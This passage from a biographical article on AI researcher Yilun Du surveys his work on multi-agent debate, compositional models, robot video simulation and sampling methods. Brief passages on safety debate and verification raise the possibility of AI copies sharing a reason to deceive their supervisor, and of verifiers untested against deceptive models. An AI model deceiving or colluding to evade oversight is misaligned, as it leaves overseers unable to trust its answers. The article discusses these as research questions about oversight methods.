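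On the easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, Microsoft's small model Phi-3 scored 45.6% alone and 53.4% with ordinary debate. One round of this training raised the score to 58.8%, and five rounds raised it to 66.0%. When a single model trained on its own debates, its score peaked after one round and then fell. However, the method requires training and running six copies of the model. It also has no protection against a mistake that most of the copies share, because the majority answer becomes the training target.

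In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) moved from debate to checking. One model writes 16 candidate answers. Several other models, called verifiers, each check one aspect of every candidate, such as the logic or the units, and reply true or false. The candidate with the most approvals is chosen. With equal numbers of candidates, this beat voting in 25 of 32 combinations of model and subject, but the checks require extra model calls. When Lifshitz and colleagues counted every call on MATH, voting did better when the total was small. Verification did better only when the total was large, reaching 69% while voting levelled off at around 61%.

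### Debate as a safety method

AI safety researchers already used the word "debate" for a different method, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2018. In their proposal, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. They wanted a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so a judge who could not have answered the question alone might be able to tell which side is right.

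Du's method has no judge or opposing sides and is meant to produce more accurate answers, a difference from Irving's version that Du and colleagues point out in their paper. Their agents' agreeableness helps them reach a consensus, but it would be a serious flaw in Irving's version, where the judge depends on each debater to attack false claims. If all the copies share a false belief, or a reason to deceive, a supervisor can learn very little from their agreement.

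Anca Dragan, a Berkeley computer scientist who was not involved in the work, told MIT News she wondered whether people could judge a model's answers better after seeing the deliberation. This question is closer to Irving's, and Du and colleagues did not test it.

### "A single model is not all you need"

Du made his general case for combining models in *Compositional Generative Modeling: A Single Model is Not All You Need* (2024), a position paper with Leslie Kaelbling, one of his doctoral advisers. They argue that researchers should build large systems from small generative models instead of training ever larger single ones.

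They first argue that several small models can learn from less data than a single model. If four variables can each take 10 values, there are $10^4$ = 10,000 combinations, and the number of examples a single model needs to learn how they occur together grows roughly in proportion. If two of the variables are independent of everything else, three separate models can learn the same distribution from about 10 + 10 + 100 = 120 examples. In a simulated maze, a model built from short pieces of trajectory predicted movement more accurately than a single model when both had little data.

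The second is the argument from Du's doctoral work that a model can generalise to new combinations if each part is familiar. The third is that existing models can be reused. For example, a small model trained on one visual style can restyle a large video model's output without retraining the large model, and a language model, a video model and an action model can together plan a task that none of them was trained on.

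This depends on knowing how to split the problem. Du and Kaelbling acknowledge that people must currently specify the structure by hand, and that methods for discovering it fail when unrelated things happen to occur together in the data.

They also say that small models are easier to understand and monitor than one large one, which is relevant to safety, but they offer no experiment to support this. Each part may well be easier to inspect, but a harmful result can come from how the parts interact, so somebody would have to monitor the interactions too.

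The paper's criticism of large models is out of date. Du and Kaelbling wrote that these models had "poor reasoning ability", had used up most of the internet's data and had reached the limits of current hardware. As evidence for composition, they reported that five debating copies of GPT-3.5 scored 58.0% on MATH, against 55.0% for the larger GPT-4. The margins of error overlapped, and the advantage didn't last. In the 2025 verification paper, GPT-4o scored 68.3% in one attempt on another sample of MATH problems. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models for their 2026 study because the strongest models' scores on standard benchmarks leave no room for debate to improve them.

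Matching a larger model by combining copies of a smaller one has also been hard. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), every arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model, including debate, scored below a single call to the 70-billion-parameter version.

That is a fair test of debate but only a partial test of the position paper, which is mainly about models that learn different things. The data argument is strongest where examples are scarce and the problem has a known structure, as in robotics. Text is plentiful, and large single models have performed better in most comparisons on language tasks so far.

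In his research statement, Du describes a longer-term aim that goes beyond the systems he has built. He wants a "fully decentralized" system in which many specialised models, for planning, perception or control, communicate with each other and combine in new ways to suit each task. Different institutions could each build one part, and running a few small models would take less energy than running one huge one. Du uses "decentralized" to describe how the software is organised, and doesn't present the design as a way to spread control over AI or to limit what AI systems can do.

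### The Safe Generative AI workshop

Du's clearest link to the AI safety field is *Safe Generative AI*, a one-day workshop he helped organise at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in Vancouver on 15 December 2024. The workshop's NeurIPS page lists eight organisers: Dianbo Liu, Ling Pan, Tailin Wu, Bonaventure Dossou, Emmanuel Bengio, Yilun Du, Dinghuai Zhang and Yoshua Bengio. Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning and one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Wu had worked with Du on combining generative models for engineering design.

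The workshop's website, Safe Generative AI Workshop (2024), opens by stating that many AI researchers believe advanced systems "could potentially put human society at risk", especially if they become smarter than humans. It then lists seven concerns that are more immediate, including harmful or biased content, adversarial attacks, privacy, and overconfidence in what models produce. Another of the seven, poor performance in situations unlike the training data, is the problem most of Du's research tries to solve. The summary on the NeurIPS page omits the sentence about society, and the reason it gives for the workshop is that nobody had held one on the subject in the previous two years.

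The Safe Generative AI Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2024) added topics such as safe exploration in scientific discovery and ways to evaluate safety. The workshop invited papers of four to eight pages, including unfinished work and papers under review elsewhere, and planned to give up to three awards.

The text about risks to society is unsigned and represents the organisers' views as a group. Du's role suggests that he thought the subject deserved a workshop, but it doesn't show that he shares Bengio's view of how likely a catastrophe is.

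### What Du has said about safety and policy

Du's remarks on safety are brief and technical. The debate paper's impact statement says only that such methods can help make language models' responses logical and factual as companies adopt them. He is more direct in his 2025 paper with Lifshitz and McIlraith, which says that verification "offers interesting opportunities for AI safety and oversight". Separate verifiers could look for harmful content or check that a model's reasoning is transparent, and weaker models could help supervise stronger ones. The experiments offer some support for the last idea, since verifiers built on two cheaper models raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on MATH from 64.7% to 72.7%. But the experiments measured only correct answers and working code, and did not test the verifiers against deceptive models.

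Du appears to have published no position on catastrophic risk from AI, on regulation, or on whether developers should release their models openly.

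## Google DeepMind and the Harvard laboratory (2024–2026)

After his doctorate, Du became a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he had earlier been an intern and visiting researcher. Du gives no start date on his website, but he held the job by December 2024, when he was already recruiting doctoral students to join him at Harvard. He moved there in autumn 2025 as an assistant professor of computer science and an investigator at the Kempner Institute. Harvard founded the institute with a $500 million gift from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative to study intelligence in brains and machines.

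As an investigator, Du runs the Embodied Minds Lab, a research group that belongs to both the Kempner Institute and Harvard's engineering school. Its members build world models, which predict how an environment will change, and use them to help agents perceive, reason and plan. They also apply generative models to scientific discovery and engineering design. In 2025 the group helped organise workshops on world models at ICML and at CoRL, a robotics conference.

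The institute also gives Du access to a large computing cluster. In an article for the institute's website, *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*, John (2026) calls it one of the most powerful in academia.

### Testing robots inside generated video

At DeepMind, Du contributed to Gemini Robotics, a family of models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. His publication list includes three Gemini Robotics reports, all written by a large team. The one closest to his own research appeared in December 2025, after his move to Harvard, and lists 22 authors alphabetically.

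Testing a robot policy, the model that chooses a robot's movements, takes many slow trials on real machines, and testing for dangerous behaviour can itself be dangerous. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested policies in generated video instead. They further trained Veo 2, Google's text-to-video diffusion model, on robot recordings until it could predict camera images from a planned sequence of robot positions.

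In a simulated trial, the policy receives a starting image and chooses its next movements. The video model generates what the robot's four cameras would then show, and the policy responds to those images. This loop runs for eight seconds, then a person watches the video and marks it a success or failure. UniSim, the video simulator that Du and Sherry Yang published in 2023, worked similarly, and Yang also co-wrote the Veo report.

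The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. They first compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulated trials ranked the versions accurately, but their success rates were lower than the real ones. The method is therefore better for choosing between policies than for estimating how often one will work.

The team then used an image editor to change the scenes, and reproduced the changes in the real world. For the strongest policy, simulation correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, two unrelated quantities would correlate at least this strongly about 7% of the time. Simulation also compared policies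 well when the background changed or toys were added. Every policy did badly with unfamiliar objects (the strongest, for example, reached for a banana when asked to put a pink brush in a bowl), so their results differed little.

The team looked for unsafe behaviour by generating scenes that combined a hazard with an ambiguous request. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

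These examples show that generated video can reveal real dangers before anyone runs the robot. But the team did not report how often the simulation raised false alarms or missed dangers, and the rate of missed dangers matters more for safety. Veo was weakest at contact with small objects, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. The eight-second videos are also too short for many accidents to develop. The work is more concrete than Du's earlier remarks on safety, though the author list does not show what he contributed.

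### From a video to a movement

John's article describes a robot system that generates a video of a task and then copies it. John does not name the preprint, but the examples of tearing tape and wiping a table match those in *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The five lead authors are at MIT and Berkeley, and Du is the last author, which usually indicates a senior researcher on the project. The system builds on the idea behind UniPi, Du's 2023 video planner, with a much larger model and tests on real robots.

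Chen and colleagues started with Wan 2.1, an open video model with 14 billion parameters, and trained it further on 1.4 million short clips from eight existing datasets. Just over three quarters of the clips show robots, and the rest show people handling objects. The researchers adjusted the robot clips to human speed, removed failed attempts and used Gemini to caption the action. Training took about 14 days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips.

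They also changed how the model uses the frames it has already seen. Ordinary video diffusion adds the same amount of noise to every frame. Diffusion Forcing, a method that Chen, Du and others published in 2024, varies the amount between frames, so a model can learn to treat clean frames as the past and noisy ones as the future. When generating a plan, Chen and colleagues strengthen the influence of the past frames $h$ by combining two scores:

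$$s = (1+w)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid h) - w\,\nabla_x \log p(x)$$

Here $x$ is the future video and $w$ sets the strength of the effect. The full formula treats the text instruction similarly. Du had used the same kind of arithmetic to combine image models.

The plan is usually a three-second video of a human hand doing the task. One program estimates the hand's pose in each frame, and another reconstructs depth and camera movement to correct the hand's position in space. A third converts the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand, and a motion solver then calculates how the arm must move to follow the wrist. For robots with a two-fingered gripper, the researchers convert the hand's motion into gripper movements.

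To test the videos alone, the researchers asked outside participants to photograph everyday scenes and propose tasks. Other people removed blurred photographs and tasks too similar to those in robot datasets, which left 100. Independent annotators judged that 59.3% of the generated videos completed the task, and that 44.0% did so without any visible physical error. For Wan 2.1 without the extra training, they judged that 39.3% completed the task.

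Real robots succeeded less often. The table adds up the results by type of robot and compares them with two models that output actions directly, π0 and OpenVLA:

| Test | Large Video Planner | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper, four standard tasks | 14 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Gripper, unfamiliar objects or scenes | 13 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Robot hand, eight tasks | 34 of 60 | – | – |

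The robot hand swept a tennis ball into a bucket in all five attempts and wiped a table in eight of ten. It opened a door in six of ten, but tore tape in only two of five and opened a box in two of ten. π0 and OpenVLA cannot control a hand with several fingers, so there is no comparison for these tasks.

Chen and colleagues trace some failures to errors in estimating the hand's pose or the scene's depth. Even a correctly estimated hand motion may not suit the robot, especially if it has a gripper, which can move in far fewer ways than a hand. The robot also carries out the whole plan without looking again, so it cannot correct mistakes along the way. Generating one plan takes several minutes on a single A100 chip, which is too slow for a robot that has to react to events.

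### Does video teach movement better than language?

π0 and OpenVLA are vision-language-action models. Their builders take a model that already understands images and text and train it to output robot movements. Du thinks this is the wrong starting point. "Language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves," he told John, whereas a model that predicts video has to learn how scenes change. He also pointed out that animals had hundreds of millions of years to evolve motor control, and that language did not teach people how to handle the physical world.

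The evolutionary argument shows that skilled movement does not require language. It supports learning from video less strongly, because animals also learn from touch and their own movements. A video of someone lifting a box does not record its weight or how hard they gripped it. Du told John that most of his tasks so far took place in fairly static settings, and that he had yet to deal with object weight and changing conditions.

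The case for vision-language-action models is that knowledge from text and images carries over to robots, for which there is much less data. They are also fast. The Gemini Robotics policies in the Veo tests, which are of this type, run on a single chip and produce 50 actions for each second of movement. But the policy that reached for a banana instead of a brush had the weakness with new objects that Du describes.

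The gripper results favour video, but not conclusively. Chen and colleagues tested π0 and OpenVLA without further training, which may have put these models at a disadvantage. The video planner wasn't trained on the test tasks either, but most of its added clips showed robots, so its lead can't come from internet video alone. The planner also depended on language models, since Gemini captioned the clips and expanded the test instructions. A fairer test would give both kinds of model the same robot data and a similar amount of computation.

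### Reasoning by sharpening a model's own distribution

Du's interest in planning extends to language models. On his website, he calls search while a trained model is being used "crucial" for effective agents. In 2025 he co-wrote two papers on reasoning methods that use more computation on each problem at this stage, and one of the methods requires no further training.

Developers usually improve a language model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Some researchers suspect that this mostly makes the model favor answers it could already give. Karan and Du (2025) asked in *Reasoning with Sampling* whether a better way of drawing answers from the original "base" model could have the same effect.

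A language model writes an answer $x$ one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer, $p(x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Karan and Du instead sample answers from $p(x)^\alpha$, scaled to add up to one. With $\alpha = 4$, the value in their main tests, an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. In the terms of Du's earlier work, this multiplies the energy of every complete answer by four.

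Lowering the temperature, a standard setting in language models, looks like the same operation. It also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so separately for each next token. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. Opening A leads to one complete answer with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, the weights are:

| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of A |
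|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 40% |
| Low temperature | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 31% |
| Power sampling | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12 | 57% |

Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of an opening's possible endings before applying the power, so it favours an opening with many mediocre endings. Power sampling applies the power to each complete answer's probability before adding them up, so it favours an opening with one strong ending. This could help with reasoning, where a promising early step can lead to a dead end.

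Calculating the exact distribution would mean adding up every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a sampling method from the 1950s. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version $x'$ in place of $x$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

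Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. The two $q$ terms correct for the model proposing some texts more often than others. The unknown normalising constant cancels. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds the next block.

Karan and Du compared this with training a model on competition mathematics using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. They tested both approaches on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 164 programming problems (HumanEval) and 198 difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond).

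| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, coding | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, maths | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, coding | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, science | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

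On a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO did better in maths and science and power sampling did better in coding, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Power sampling's coding lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was only six problems. Its enormous lead on Phi-3.5-mini is due more to GRPO's poor result than to power sampling, since GRPO left that model worse at coding than it was before training.

Low temperature alone also explains much of the improvement. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the maths test by 19.4 percentage points, and power sampling added another 5.8. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Their main results do not include a majority vote among nine ordinary answers, which would use about as many tokens. Majority voting had proved hard for Du's multi-agent debate to beat.

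Power sampling clearly outperformed GRPO when the model could make several attempts, solving more problems in two or more tries. Its answers varied more, whereas GRPO tended to repeat similar answers, so further attempts helped less. Power sampling also needs no answer key, so it can be used on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, it beat GRPO for all three models, but by less than one percentage point each time.

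The results support the view that reinforcement learning partly brings out abilities that a base model already has. They come from small models and a single set of training problems, so they are weak evidence of what much larger training runs can add. Sharpening also can't correct a mistake to which the model assigns a higher probability than the right answer. Later work has concentrated on making the method faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling, and cites other attempts.

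### Solving large puzzles from small parts

Oarga and Du (2025) returned to adding energies in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*. They trained a model to assign low energy to correct solutions of a small problem, then added together many copies of that energy to solve a larger problem.

Their simplest example was the eight queens puzzle, in which no two queens on a chessboard may share a row, column or diagonal. The model learned what a valid row looks like from a single solved board. Oarga and Du applied it to every row, column and diagonal, then added the resulting energies, so a board with low total energy should satisfy all the rules.

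A sum of many energies has false minima, which are wrong solutions that any small change makes worse. Oarga and Du therefore improve many candidate boards in parallel. At each step, the program copies candidates in proportion to $e^{-E}$, where $E$ is a candidate's energy, then adds noise and moves each copy towards lower energy. For example, if two candidates had energies 1 and 3, the first would receive about 88% of the copies. Poor candidates disappear, and the noise keeps the remaining ones from becoming identical.

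With 1,024 candidates, 97 of 100 attempts produced a valid board, compared with 41 for the best rival neural method. With eight candidates, only 9 attempts did. On a smaller board with four queens, eight candidates were enough to produce 99 valid boards. Langevin dynamics produced 5 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 11, although Du's 2023 paper had used these samplers to repair combinations of image models.

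The other puzzles were harder. In 3-SAT, the task is to set variables to true or false so that all of a list of short conditions hold. Oarga and Du trained a model on single conditions, combined these parts to handle whole problems, and then trained the combined model on complete problems. It solved 91 of 100 problems with 20 variables, while the best rival solved 58. On problems with 50 variables, the lead shrank to 43 against 37. Without the training on complete problems, the combined model solved 57 of the 20-variable problems, about as many as the best rival.

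In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, the method usually left fewer conflicts than its rivals but rarely came close to a perfect solution. On one set of large random graphs it averaged 29 conflicts, compared with 54 for the best rival. On another it did slightly worse, with 59 against a rival's 55. In small crosswords it got 80.4% of letters and 50.5% of words right, compared with 78.0% and 60.0% for Tree of Thoughts, a search method for language models.

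The comparisons included only neural networks and language models, although conventional programs solve the eight queens puzzle and 3-SAT problems of this size almost instantly. The work is valuable because it shows that a network can learn a rule from small examples and apply it to larger problems, as Du has claimed for composition since his doctorate. It also shows how quickly the search becomes difficult. *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this difficulty by requiring each energy function to be convex, or bowl-shaped. The sum of convex functions is also convex, so the total has no false minima.

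### Honours since 2025

Du's recent honours are mostly conference selections. NeurIPS accepted the Oarga and Du paper for its main 2025 conference, and Du lists it as a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers. He also lists two oral presentations at ICLR 2026, *Reasoning with Sampling* and *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, the second of which he wrote with nine others. Another paper he co-wrote, on how language models change during training, was an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025. He appears to have won no named award since the ICLR prize for UniSim in 2024. In September 2026 the Kempner Institute still listed him in both his Harvard posts.
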